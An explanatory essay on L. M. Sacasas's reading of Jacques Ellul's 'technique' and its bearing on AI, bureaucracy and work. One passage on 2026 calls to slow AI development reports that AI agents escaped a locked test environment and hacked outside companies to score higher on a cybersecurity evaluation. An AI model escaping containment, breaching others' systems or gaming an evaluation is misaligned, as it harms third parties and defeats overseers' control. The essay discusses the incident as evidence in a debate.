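# L. M. Sacasas on Jacques Ellul's "technique" and artificial intelligence

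## Ellul's idea of technique and how Sacasas came to use it

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas is an American essayist who writes about technology and its moral consequences. Much of his work draws on Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and Protestant lay theologian, who argued that the modern search for the most efficient method in every field of life was no longer under human control. Ellul called the sum of these methods "technique". He set out the argument in 1954, when few people had seen a computer, in a book whose English title is *The Technological Society*. Sacasas has applied the argument to smartphones, social media and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI).

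### Sacasas's route to Ellul

Sacasas found Ellul through a question about religious belief. He told Davis in *What Are People For* that, as a graduate student in theology, he read *The Way of the (Modern) World* by the sociologist Craig Gay. Gay wanted to know why many Christians profess a faith and then live as "practical atheists". He thought that economic, political and technological structures shape people's habits before any reasoning starts, and that these habits then override the creed. A common explanation in the churches is instead that believers know too little and need better teaching. Gay's chapter on science and technology introduced Sacasas to Ellul, along with the American critic Lewis Mumford and the philosophers Hannah Arendt and Martin Heidegger.

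This origin shaped how Sacasas reads Ellul. In *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, he told the interviewer, Sam, that he cared about technological structures partly because he cared about becoming a certain kind of person. Ellul wrote *The Technological Society* as a sociologist describing a whole civilization, and kept most of his theology for other books. Sacasas reads it with a more personal question in mind, about what repeatedly using a tool does to the user. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*, which he read later, pushed him further in this direction, and he came to think that tools form people's desires as well as express them.

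Sacasas started a blog, The Frailest Thing, in the summer of 2010, as he recalls in *The Tourist and the Pilgrim*, a post there announcing a collection of his essays. The name comes from Pascal, who wrote that only life stands between us and heaven or hell, and that life is the frailest thing in the world. He started a newsletter, The Convivial Society, in 2018, and it eventually replaced the blog. His day job is at the Christian Study Center of Gainesville, Florida. He was its associate director in 2020, according to an author's note in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society for which he has written, and has since become its executive director. He says his writing tries to lead readers to the authors he admires, and he describes himself as a moderate person drawn to radical authors. So he takes up the parts of Ellul's work he can use rather than offering a systematic commentary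 on it.

Sacasas also draws on Ivan Illich and Marshall McLuhan. His newsletter's title honours Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* and, "more subtly", he told Sam, Ellul's *The Technological Society*, since a convivial society is the opposite of a technological one. Illich (1926–2002) was a Vienna-born Catholic priest, historian and social critic. He argued that schools, hospitals and transport systems, once they grow past a certain scale, make people dependent and defeat their own purposes. Sacasas names him as a main influence, and Mars Hill Audio (2021) devoted a whole conversation with Sacasas to Illich's ideas. McLuhan (1911–1980) was a Canadian literary scholar who described media as extensions of the human body and senses. He held that a medium changes how people perceive and associate, regardless of the content it carries. Sacasas groups him with Neil Postman and Walter Ong, from whom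 he learned that tools mediate both how people see the world and how they act on it.

It is sometimes hard to tell which of these writers Sacasas is drawing on. He says that Illich was indebted to Ellul, and Illich said so himself in a 1993 talk. Illich's friend Jean Robert, whom *Postscript Tools for Conviviality Argument Insight Influence Three Decades Later* (2022) quotes, preferred to say that the two worked "on parallel tracks". On either view, an idea that Sacasas takes from Illich may resemble one of Ellul's without being Ellul's. The difference matters most where Sacasas writes about perception and the senses, because Illich and McLuhan offer much more on these subjects than *The Technological Society* does.

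### What Ellul meant by technique

Ellul was born in Bordeaux and taught the history of law and institutions at its university. He had worried about *la technique* since the 1930s, according to Plough's *Jacques Ellul Prophet of the Tech Age*, and publishers rejected his book several times before it came out in France. Its French title means roughly "Technique, or the stake of the century". American interest came a little later. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* opens its account of Ellul with a meeting in Santa Barbara, California, in March 1962, where some two dozen experts spent a week discussing technology and human affairs. The editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* paid for it. The novelist Aldous Huxley had urged an English translation of Ellul's book, and John Wilkinson's appeared in 1964.

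Wilkinson was right to keep the word "technique" where a reader might expect "technology". In a note at the front of the book, Ellul defines technique as the "totality of methods" that people have worked out by reason and that are absolutely efficient, whatever part of life they serve, and warns that he does not mean machines, technology, or any particular procedure for reaching an end. He adds in parentheses that the efficiency is relative to "a given stage of development", so a method counts only until someone finds a better one.

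The condition that people arrive at the method rationally separates modern technique from inherited skill. A potter who shapes clay as her mother did has an inherited skill, and Ellul grants that every society has had operations of this kind. Modern technique begins when somebody compares the available ways of doing the work, measures the results and keeps the best one. Ellul calls this the search for the one best means.

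Ellul's "technique" covers procedures as well as machines. The manager of an insurance office might buy typewriters to get letters out faster, then time her clerks and find that a printed form with numbered boxes, passed from desk to desk in a fixed order, saves more time than the typewriters did. Both the form and the typewriter belong to technique because in each case she compared methods by their measured yield and adopted the better one. Ellul's list in the first chapter includes mechanical technique, card indexes and libraries, economic planning, the organization of armies and administrations, and what he calls human techniques, which range from medicine to propaganda. *The Technological System*, a chapter of Elwell's 2026 book on Ellul, also includes the underlying habits of mind, such as a preference for what one can calculate, predict and control.

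Ellul's concept of technique is broad enough to cover a turbine, a filing system and an advertising campaign, so it can seem to explain everything, and a critic may fairly ask what it excludes. Ellul would have to answer that it excludes custom, play, prayer and improvised judgment, at least until somebody starts to optimize them.

### The features of modern technique

In the second chapter of *The Technological Society*, Ellul describes how modern technique differs from the techniques of earlier societies. He briefly discusses two features that other writers had already covered. One is rationality, by which he means the division of work into standard steps that leave little room for spontaneity. The other is artificiality, in that people who live by technique live increasingly among human-made things and less in nature.

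He gives more care to what he calls the automatism of technical choice. When several methods exist for the same task and their yields have been measured, Ellul says, no choice remains. To him, the method with the higher yield is better in the same way that four is greater than three, and a person can only register the result. A firm, an army or a state might still keep to an older method out of custom or conscience, but Ellul thinks it will lose in competition with rivals that do not. People still believe they are choosing, and they are content, because they have already taken the side of efficiency.

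The comparison with arithmetic is too strong. Four exceeds three on one scale, but the claims office could measure speed, the number of wrongful refusals, or how claimants felt about their treatment. These measures may favour different forms, so somebody has to decide which one counts. Ellul himself reports a complaint against capitalism that partly undermines his argument, which is that firms hold back inventions that would not be profitable. He uses it to show that the public has accepted efficiency so completely as the standard that it now considers obstructing efficiency the offence. This is a shrewd point about public opinion, but if firms can hold back a better method for the sake of profit, then comparing methods does not by itself determine the choice. Automatism is most convincing where rivals compete on a single agreed measure, and it becomes less convincing as the number of measures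 grows.

The next feature of technique Ellul describes is self-augmentation. He writes that technique has reached a point where it advances almost without decisive human intervention. Thousands of technicians each add a small improvement, mostly without a common plan, and none of them sets the overall direction. Each new method provides means for others, often in distant fields. The internal combustion engine, for example, made both the car and the submarine practical. Each method also creates technical problems that people can only address with more technique. Ellul derives two laws from this. Within a given civilization, technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically rather than arithmetically, because every addition can combine with what already exists.

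Ellul's history of the textile trade shows the need and the means working together. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers use more yarn than spinners could make. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright built a power loom to catch up. Larger mills in turn required new ways of organizing finance, transport and labour. Ellul tells this story under a separate heading, the necessary linking together of techniques, but it is also the chapter's plainest case of self-augmentation. Sacasas told Davis, similarly, that a railway carriage is no use without a network of tracks, and that the network required people to coordinate their clocks, which is how the United States came to have time zones.

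Because techniques interlock, Ellul argues, no one can keep the good ones and discard the bad. He calls this feature monism and illustrates it with the police. Everyone wants them to catch criminals, and they do so more reliably the more they know about everybody. Improving police work therefore leads by ordinary steps to supervising the whole population, even if no official acts in bad faith. Another feature is universalism, meaning that the same methods spread to every country, whatever its traditions, and to every activity within each country.

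The other features of technique converge on autonomy, which is also the most disputed. Ellul introduces it through Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers' movements to find the best way of doing each job. Taylor treated the industrial plant as a closed organism and an end in itself, and Ellul extends this view to all of technique. He argues that politics and the economy respond to technical change more than they direct it. Moral judgment has no influence on technique either, because an engineer or administrator who asks whether a method works will not accept "it is wrong" as an answer. A society may still have moral rules, but they come from outside technique, and in practice people revise a rule sooner than they give up a method. Ellul concludes that human beings cannot be autonomous if technique is.

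Many readers have called this fatalism. Ellul replied in his foreword to the American edition that he was describing collective tendencies, which leave room for individual action, and that modern people are determined differently from their ancestors, but not more so. He also names three events that would upset his forecast: a general war, an intervention by God, or a growing number of people who see the threat to their personal and spiritual life and resolve to assert their freedom. The third is a large exception because it makes technique's autonomy a description of what happens while most people go along, rather than a law. It also leaves a role for a writer like Sacasas, who wants his readers to stop and think.

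### Persons and machines

Sacasas gave an early summary of Ellul's idea in *Technique, Perception, and Friendship*, a post on The Frailest Thing. The post gives Ellul's definition and then explains that Ellul was attacking machines less than "the society that reduces persons to machines". It is plainly right that machines were not his main target, since his prefatory note also distinguishes technique from machines. Ellul's first chapter supports the part about reducing persons to machines. It calls the machine pure technique, the ideal toward which all technique strives, and says that technique "transforms everything it touches into a machine". But Sacasas puts the damage to persons at the centre, as one would expect of somebody who came to the subject from theology, whereas Ellul's definition is about methods and does not mention persons. Sacasas also blames society, which Ellul held was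 no longer in charge.

The same post attributes to Ellul a sentence saying that technique "enslaves people" while offering them only the illusion of freedom. It gives no page number, and the wording reads more like a commentator's summary than Ellul's prose, so it is not reliable enough to quote as his. The idea is close to what Ellul writes in the book about autonomy and about automatism, where people lose the power to choose and are satisfied. But those passages describe people who have come to share the standard that governs them, while "enslaves" suggests a master who imposes it from outside.

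In a later essay, "The Myth of the Machine" (quoted in Ramones, 2023, *Problems of the modern technological world*), Sacasas defines technique as an imperative to optimize all of human experience for efficiency. This shifts the emphasis again, from the methods people have to their sense that they must use them.

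## How means take the place of ends

Sacasas calls technique an imperative in *The Myth of the Machine*, a 2022 essay in his newsletter, The Convivial Society. The essay is mainly about the machine as a model for human affairs, and it discusses Ellul only briefly, about halfway through. Sacasas argues that since the seventeenth century people in the West have hoped for knowledge free of anyone's viewpoint, then for courts and governments that favour nobody, and later for neutral tools that would reliably do good. Each time they pictured something that runs by itself and is free of values. He calls this picture a myth because of its influence, and does not mean that it was a lie.

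Drawing on Ellul, Sacasas says that one key symptom of technique is the displacement of ends by means. People concentrate on methods until the methods become goals. They come to care more about whether they can do something, and do it faster, than about why they should.

Ellul's "totality of methods" is a stock, and a method that a hospital owns but never uses still belongs to it. Sacasas's version is an imperative, which people can disobey and which needs somebody who feels bound by it, so his version is partly a claim about motives. This helps to explain why people measure their own sleep when no competitor is forcing them to, but it also weakens the link with Ellul's automatism, which works through competition regardless of what anybody feels.

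Sacasas also offers his own explanation of why people lost sight of ends. He quotes the historian Leo Marx, who argued that Americans in the early republic wanted better technology as a means to social goals, but came during the nineteenth century to treat it as the measure of progress itself. Following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, Sacasas also looks further back, to the religious violence in Europe after the Reformation. Neutral procedures appealed to people who had seen their neighbours fight over the true and the good. Ellul attributes the change to measured efficiency, whereas in this account people had a respectable reason to set their ends aside. Sacasas calls this the dark side of his argument, because he does not know what will contain such conflicts if the procedures fail.

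### A rate and a purpose

Means can take the place of ends without anybody intending it, as an invented example shows. A city office decides applications for a disability allowance. Late decisions hurt people who have no other income, so the council publishes the share of applications decided within fourteen days, which is 62 per cent. The office then buys an AI system that reads each application, asks for missing papers, and closes the file if the applicant does not answer within a week. The share rises to 94 per cent. Before the change, staff closed 30 of every 1,000 files for missing papers and decided the other 970 on their merits, often late. Now the system closes 150, and only 850 people find out whether they qualify. The extra closures do not lower the published share, because a closed file counts as a decision.

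Nobody in the office has decided that speed matters more than getting the money to the people entitled to it. But the council ties next year's budget to the rate, and a clerk who phones applicants to help them find a doctor's letter now lowers the rate. The managers also use it to compare suppliers when the contract comes up for renewal.

Economists call part of this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A manager might sensibly propose a better measure, perhaps the share of eligible residents who actually receive the allowance, but that manager is still judging the measure by the office's purpose. The displacement is complete only when nobody in the office can judge the measure this way any more, or when doing so changes nothing.

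Some real cases follow the same pattern, though less neatly. Samuel Matlack, in his essay on Ellul in The New Atlantis, applies the idea to standardized testing in American schools, where everyone works to raise scores and loses sight of what an education is for. Sacasas's own example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of more than 87 million Facebook users under false pretences. Sacasas (2018) points out in *The Tech Backlash We Really Need* that Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about protecting user data. Hardly anyone asked whether political campaigns should rely on harvested voter data at all.

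Sacasas describes bureaucracies as rule-based machines that people designed to take over judgment. He thinks some people now hope to hand judgment over to AI algorithms entirely, because human officials never became as impartial as bureaucracy was meant to make them. In the invented office, the clerk with the telephone could still bend the procedure to serve its purpose, but the new system takes away most of her chances to do so.

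### Who could set the ends

An obvious remedy is to put means back under the control of ends. Ellul examined it in a 1983 essay, "The Search for Ethics in a Technicist Society". Sacasas posted excerpts from the essay on The Frailest Thing in January 2018, under the title *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics*.

Ellul distinguishes three meanings of "ends." Ideal ends are values such as justice and freedom. Goals are broader aims, such as a nation's. Objectives are immediate, such as the problem a researcher is trying to solve this year. Science and technique, he says, develop according to objectives, only "rarely and accidentally" in relation to goals, and never for the sake of ideals. In the allowance office, the fourteen-day target is an objective, the city's policy of reducing poverty is a goal, and justice to disabled people is an ideal end. The engineers who built the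 system worked to meet the target. On Ellul's account, theologians and philosophers who proclaim the ideal cannot get a specialist to abandon a line of research for it.

"Rarely and accidentally" is hard to reconcile with the Apollo programme, in which a government chose a national goal and organized a great deal of engineering around it. Ellul could answer, correctly, that the goal influenced the engineers only once somebody had broken it down into objectives, such as a given thrust or weight, but those objectives would not have existed without the goal. His claim about ideals is stronger, because an ideal is much harder to turn into a specification without losing part of it.

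He then asks who is supposed to impose the ends, and goes through the candidates. Most politicians cannot grasp technique. Each specialist understands only a tiny part of it, and each citizen uses only a tiny part. The public as a whole does not know that technique forms a system. He says "Councils of the Wise" have often served mainly to show their own importance, and he thinks no better of international commissions and treaties. All these people also grew up inside technique, which has already shaped them. He concludes that no one knows who could impose the ends.

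The argument works best against anybody who hopes to direct all of technique at once. It is weaker against smaller ambitions, because a legislator can forbid one use of one method without understanding the whole technical system. Four years after the essay, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to phase out chemicals that worked very well in refrigerators but were destroying the ozone layer. Substitutes were on the way, which made agreement easier, and Ellul might say that one technique simply replaced another. But the governments made the change to protect the ozone layer, not to improve refrigeration.

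### Technical humanism

Many companies say they design for people's wellbeing, as many did in Ellul's day. In December 2018 Sacasas posted a long passage from *The Technological Society* on the hope that technicians themselves might look after human interests, under the heading *Jacques Ellul Was Not Impressed With "Technical Humanism"*.

Technical humanism is the attempt to make techniques kinder to the people who live with them. Experts study workers' fatigue, nerves, pleasures and opinions, and adjust the work accordingly. Ellul thinks they do so because people's feelings have begun to interfere with results, which the technician treats as one more technical problem. Philosophers and literary people call the result humanism only afterwards. Ellul takes this order as evidence that the changes were not made out of real concern for people, since such concern would have come before the intervention.

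Ellul draws a comparison with soil. Large-scale farming in the United States, he writes, treated the land savagely, and humanists protested. The technicians paid no attention until harvests declined. Then research, for which Ellul credits Sir Albert Howard's work on Indian agriculture, showed that bad treatment exhausts trace elements in the soil and that organic fertilizers work better than artificial ones. The technicians began to recommend moderation, and nature lovers rejoiced at the new respect for the earth, but Ellul insists that the motive was yield. Howard is an odd choice of example, because he was a well-known opponent of chemical farming and clearly did care about the soil. The example is therefore better evidence of why the recommendation spread than of why anyone made it.

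Ellul anticipates the objection that motives do not matter if the soil, or the worker, ends up better treated. He answers that this treatment lasts only as long as it is efficient. If exploiting people became more efficient, nothing in the arrangement would prevent it. This is a strong argument that good treatment is not guaranteed, but it sets a standard that few human institutions meet. A good employer or a good law can turn bad too, and people usually deal with that by watching them.

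Sacasas applies the passage first to the wave of devices and apps that count steps and record sleep so that users can calibrate themselves. He thinks people need this calibration because modern life, partly through its technology, has become unlivable, and that the remedy is now sold by the same forces that caused the problem. He also applies the passage to the revival of "tech humanism" among people who want to soften the effects of digital products. Its best-known organization is the Center for Humane Technology, which he had already discussed in his essay on the tech backlash. The center campaigns against products that capture people's attention, and its main figure is Tristan Harris, a former Silicon Valley insider. Sacasas calls its efforts the best that the backlash can offer, but says that they amount to recalibrating the system, which becomes stronger as reformers work out its bugs.

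Sacasas's deeper complaint is that the center speaks of "our humanity" and "how we want to live" as though people agreed on what these mean. In The Frailest Thing's *Why We Can't Have Humane Technology*, he argues that ethical reform will fail because there is no public consensus about human flourishing, and that technology both benefits from this lack of consensus and worsens it. He adds that partial reform is not useless, and in the backlash essay he supports regulation wherever it would bring more just results. But if reform strengthens the system and is also worth pursuing, readers would want a way to tell good reforms from harmful ones, and he offers none.

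These essays do not discuss AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, so applying the argument to it goes beyond Sacasas. Part of the argument applies easily, since a company has commercial reasons to want a model that does what its users ask, and its staff must turn "what people value" into evaluation scores, which replaces an ideal end with an objective. The order of events fits less well, because philosophers and researchers were writing about controlling advanced AI long before there was a product whose sales could suffer. By Ellul's own test, a concern that comes first has some claim to be real.

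### Does anyone decide?

In the passage on humanism, Ellul writes that it might one day be in technique's "interest" to mutilate people, though methods have no interests. Critics have objected to this way of writing since at least 1962. At the Santa Barbara conference that year, Matlack recounts in *The New Atlantis*, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of Ellul's paper but thought Ellul made technology into a Frankenstein's monster. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, found the idea of technique too broad. Robert Watson-Watt, the Scottish radar pioneer, joked that Ellul's pessimism came from a diet of printed paper.

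Piel's objection has held up best. In *The Technological Society* Ellul uses technique to explain jazz, Montessori schools and professional sport, and Matlack concedes that such claims, taken at face value, are "rotten sociology". He prefers to read them as deliberate exaggeration, as Ellul's translator did. A sociologist who reviewed the book complained that its thesis was unfalsifiable because it was largely true by definition. If every restraint on technique counts as a further technique, no event could be evidence against technique's autonomy, and the claim that technique is autonomous gives little information about any particular event.

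Other critics accept that something is driving the changes Ellul describes but think he has misidentified it. Most large technical systems have owners, and owners and officials decide what to build. The technology critic Jathan Sadowski, as Forelle (2026) reports in a review of his recent book, holds that much of what looks new in digital systems is ordinary capitalism, and that no one can criticize the technology properly without criticizing capitalism. *Critical Constructivism* describes a related challenge from scholars who study the various actors behind a technology and reject the idea that technology has "imperatives" to which societies must submit. Sacasas uses the same word to define technique.

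In a 2010 article, Leo Marx argued that technology as such "makes nothing happen", and that people who treat it as an agent excuse themselves from hard decisions and then feel politically powerless. Nathan Schneider, who found the passage in a footnote by Sacasas, applies the point to AI in *Shells and peripherals*. He notes that some people expect AI to solve the climate crisis that politics did not, while others fear a rogue AI more than the politics of arms races. He thinks both groups lose sight of what citizens could do together. If he is right, believing that technique is autonomous may help cause the passivity that Ellul deplored.

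Sacasas accepts part of this. He has long advised writers to use the word "technology" with care and to remember that causes are usually "complex and distributed" (*10 Points of Unsolicited Advice for Tech Writers*). The footnote that Schneider found is in *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, from June 2026. There Sacasas agrees with Marx that the word impedes thought and obscures responsibility, but says he departs from him on "some of his claims about the agency of our material culture". He does not say which claims. He gives a fuller hint in *Technoculture and the Plausibility of Unbelief* (2023), where he doubts that one word can usefully cover both toothbrushes and telecommunication satellites, but maintains that people need to be able to discuss the whole material surroundings of their lives as well as each device. This position is modest. Surroundings can affect people without intending anything,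 as a steep staircase keeps some visitors out of a building, and it is still fair to ask who is responsible for them.

Sacasas replies to those who put ownership first that the nature of the technology matters too. In The Frailest Thing's *Destructive Scale* he objects to an "often myopic" focus on political economy, and relies on Illich's claim that once an enterprise grows large enough to threaten society, it no longer matters whether individuals, corporations or the state own it. This claim is about scale, so it does not show that ownership is irrelevant below that point. Soviet history gives it some support, since Soviet factories had no private shareholders and were notorious for meeting output quotas with goods that nobody wanted. The Soviet case counts against blaming everything on profit, but it does not show that no one was choosing, because party officials had set those quotas.

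### The calls to slow down in 2026

A recent episode, which Sacasas does not use in the essays discussed here, offers a test of the autonomy claim. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did so to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, a rather literal case of a measure replacing its purpose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adjust.

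A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they were asking for the ability to slow down in case that ever became necessary.

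In November Amodei made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

At first sight all this supports Ellul. The people who build the most advanced systems say that competition prevents them from setting the pace themselves, and competition is also what drives automatism in Ellul's account. The Axios headline compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies would each prefer that both slow down, but if only one slows, it loses its lead and the danger remains because the other carries on. Each therefore keeps going whatever it expects the other to do, and they arrive at a result that neither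 wanted.

The dilemma also suggests that Ellul was wrong to think people caught in automatism are content, since the signatories plainly are not. They can state an end, avoiding a catastrophe, and they can see that their means are outpacing it. But they have no way to bind their rivals, as governments do in other fields by law or treaty. This explanation doesn't require technique to have a direction of its own. The employees have also answered Ellul's question about who should impose ends, even if he would have dismissed their answer as another international commission.

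He would have had some grounds for doubt. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who is so slow that he needs a whole day to say hello. The signatories largely want more technique from those institutions, in the form of tests, assessments and tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, makes a good case for preparing these in advance, since governments and companies that wait may be unable to coordinate. But Sacasas complained that people ask how fast and forget to ask why. Slowing down addresses only the first question, and a company could satisfy every item on Amodei's list without explaining what the next model is for.

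Those who put political economy first read the calls for restraint differently. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That may be partly true. The calls for restraint would then be a choice firms made in their own interest, which again leaves technique without a will of its own.

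On balance, the episode is evidence against treating the autonomy of technique as a law, but it supports automatism as a description of unregulated competition. The evidence is limited, because asking for restraint is much easier than accepting it. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop for a time after a scare. A harder test would come if Congress created a power to block training and an agency used it against a model that worked and would have made money.

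## How people are fitted to machines and then replaced by them

Ellul thought that growing up with technology compromised people's ability to judge it. That would apply to the staff of any agency with the power to block an AI training run. In the 1983 essay on ethics that Sacasas excerpted on The Frailest Thing, Ellul writes that technique is a "given" for a newborn child. Schools teach children to live with it, including how to cross the street at the lights, and then prepare them for technical jobs. Work, shopping, news, television and computer games continue the training in adult life. Ellul says that technique has "pre-adapted" the people who are supposed to master it, and that they obviously cannot do so with any independence.

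The word "obviously" is unwarranted. Ellul himself went to school in a technical society, and people raised in a church or a political party sometimes become its best-informed critics. The passage better supports a weaker claim, that people seldom notice an arrangement they learned before they were old enough to question it.

Later in the essay Ellul describes, and rejects, a moral attitude that treats technique as the ultimate fact, to which people must adapt. On this view, inherited feelings, principles and beliefs keep technique from working as well as it could, so it is right to get rid of them. "Adaptation becomes a moral criterion," he writes. People who do not fit in are then at fault, and nobody needs to ask whether the arrangement was a good one.

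### Beacons for cyclists

Sacasas gives an example in *The Human-Built World Is Not Built For Humans* (The Convivial Society, 2021). The US House of Representatives had just passed an infrastructure bill with money for research on beacons that cyclists and pedestrians would wear so autonomous vehicles could detect them. This reminded him of Illich, who wrote in *Deschooling Society* that people who try to build a wholly man-made environment find they must keep remaking themselves to fit it.

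Illich knew a Mexican village where no more than a dozen cars passed each day. One villager sat down to play dominoes outside his home, as he had probably done since he was young, but the spot was now part of a paved road. A speeding car killed him. The tourist who told Illich about it was deeply upset, but still said the man "had it coming to him". Sacasas imagines a bystander saying the same of a cyclist who was not wearing her beacon.

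Sacasas brings in Ellul late in the essay, quoting the "pre-adapted" passage for its mention of traffic lights. He does not quote the sentence about adaptation as a moral criterion there, but the tourist was applying that criterion.

The bill funded research and did not require anyone to wear a beacon, and beacons might well save lives. Children have also always had to learn about rivers, fires and animals. Sacasas's argument is stronger when he asks who has to change. A legislature could require manufacturers to build vehicles that detect cyclists without beacons. If courts instead reduced the damages awarded to injured cyclists who were not wearing one, an optional device would become a duty without anyone voting for it.

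Ellul described adaptation in factories some thirty years before the ethics essay, in the chapter of *The Technological Society* on human techniques. Parts of that chapter appear in Ellul and Lewis's *Excerpts from Ellul's "Human Techniques," The Technological Society* (2024). He grants that engineers increasingly adapt machines to people, and calls this a great improvement, but he thinks it entails the complete adaptation of people to machines. In his account, new assembly-line workers often feel uneasy and want to leave, but they need the wage, so they force themselves to adjust. When pollsters question them later, they say they are satisfied, and the idea of change frightens them. The pollsters conclude that the workers are happy, but Ellul concludes that the work has deprived them of initiative and responsibility. He allows that this may not be true of every worker.

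Polls cannot test a claim that treats both complaints and contentment as signs of harm. Studying workers' behavior might test it, for instance by looking at whether they still take initiative outside the factory. Ellul appeals to psychological investigations on this point but does not name them in the passage.

### Where the techniques meet

Ellul thinks this happened without anyone planning it. A film director works on an audience's emotions, and a vocational adviser works on a young person's choice of job. Each deals with only part of a person and can honestly deny attacking the whole. But whole systems of techniques act on the same person, and Ellul calls the result an "operational totalitarianism" in which no part of anyone's life is independent of them. Studying the techniques one at a time would not reveal this, so he proposes to judge them by their combined effect on a person.

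Ellul expected that technicians would need a "new technique of organization" to fit the pieces together, and that ways of influencing individuals would then develop very fast. Sacasas suggests on The Frailest Thing that this can be read as a prophecy that digital technology has fulfilled. He sees the smartphone as the symbol of convergence, because political, economic, psychological and social techniques all reach people through it.

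A courier's phone, for example, may hold the app that assigns her deliveries, the map that times them, her customers' ratings, her bank account, a game and a political advertisement. The engineers who made the map only help her find her way, but she has to live with all of these things at once, and no one person or company is responsible for the strain she feels at the end of a shift.

"Totalitarianism" is still the wrong word for her situation, because it implies a common direction, while the game's makers and the delivery company's managers compete for her attention. Ellul's claim is easier to defend than his word for it, since he says the techniques already form a unity in the person they act on, whether or not the technicians have combined them.

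The phone also records the courier's work. When a program gives her instructions and logs her results, the company can easily ask which remaining steps still need her.

### "Render Unto the Machine"

In "Render Unto the Machine", a 2023 essay in The Convivial Society, Sacasas describes a pattern in reports of how ordinary people and institutions were using generative AI. People repeatedly found that a task was easy to automate because it was already formulaic, such as thoughtless writing, box-checking or bureaucratic hoop-jumping. He concludes that AI is especially good at displacing people where they had already conformed to the pattern of a machine. He quotes Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, on how office workers may use AI to write documents, send them to inboxes that AI also manages, and find out that no human was reading them.

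Sacasas makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI most easily takes over work that institutions had already made mechanical. The second is that people find it plausible that a machine could replace them, and may even welcome it, because they have already handed over many of their basic competences. He writes that modern institutions have been "schooling people toward their own future obsolescence". A person could accept the second claim and doubt the first, since people can feel replaceable in jobs that no machine can yet do.

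Sacasas explicitly bases this argument on Illich, particularly his view that schools, medicine and transport teach people to think themselves inadequate. Illich called the professions attached to these institutions "disabling". Sacasas adds that the system was "unaligned" with human values before AI arrived, because it required people to conform to inhuman standards of scale, speed, efficiency and profitability. He borrows the word from AI alignment research and applies it to the employers and institutions that deploy AI.

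The essay does not mention Ellul, but its account of work closely matches his. Sacasas describes jobs stripped of initiative, thought, judgment and responsibility, and Ellul said that assembly-line workers lost initiative and responsibility. But Ellul expected the worker and the machine to become inseparable, and thought a fully technical world would have no place for people who could not adapt. Sacasas thinks the people who adapted best are most at risk, because their work is now the easiest to automate.

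Sacasas's main illustration is a long call he made to a credit card company. As the company transferred him between departments, he encountered three kinds of agent: an automated service, employees who followed the company's script so closely in speech and action that they resembled the machine, and finally a person who took some responsibility for his problem. Reaching that person changed the experience. Sacasas insists that the scripted employees were persons with full moral standing and that the fault lay mainly with the system. In a later comment he adds that he may have had the greater duty to resist treating others mechanically, since he was less entangled in the system than they were.

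The title comes from the Gospel story in which Jesus, asked about paying taxes to Caesar, points to Caesar's image on a coin and says to give Caesar what is his. In the Jewish tradition human beings bear the image of God, so the whole person belongs to God. Sacasas proposes a similar division: "Let the machine have everything that is stamped with its spirit." To keep the rest, people would need at least a provisional account of what it is good for them to do even if a machine could do it faster or more cheaply. The Examined Life's podcast interview *Michael Sacasas* discusses the same question.

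The phone call shows why the division is difficult. The employee who followed the script and the one who helped had the same job, so the mechanical quality came from how one of them did it. A company that automates the job because most of it is scripted will also remove the employee who departed from the script.

### Which tasks people hand to AI

Evidence on the claim about work is mixed, and the most direct study goes against Sacasas. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) used a dataset of four million conversations with Claude that Anthropic had matched to job tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 3,514 tasks from 1 to 10 on 35 qualities, such as how repetitive each task is and how much originality it needs. People used Claude most for creative, complex tasks with little routine,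 and least for standardized ones.

The pattern is weak, though. Idea generation had the strongest correlation with use, at 0.173, which accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in how the tasks rank. Frequent repetition had a correlation of −0.131. Use of Claude also doesn't measure job losses, and Agarwal and colleagues note that companies may automate highly repetitive work with software that involves no chatting. In addition, Gemini scored descriptions of tasks rather than how people carry them out. Writing promotional copy sounds creative even in an office that has used the same template for years, and Sacasas's own first example is thoughtless writing.

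Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, looked at employment instead. He had AI models score all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET by whether the worker produces a first version of something (execution) or judges whether it is right (evaluation). On a random sample of 200 tasks, the scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four human coders. White-collar occupations heavy in execution grew more slowly in every period since 2012, with no break in the trend after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

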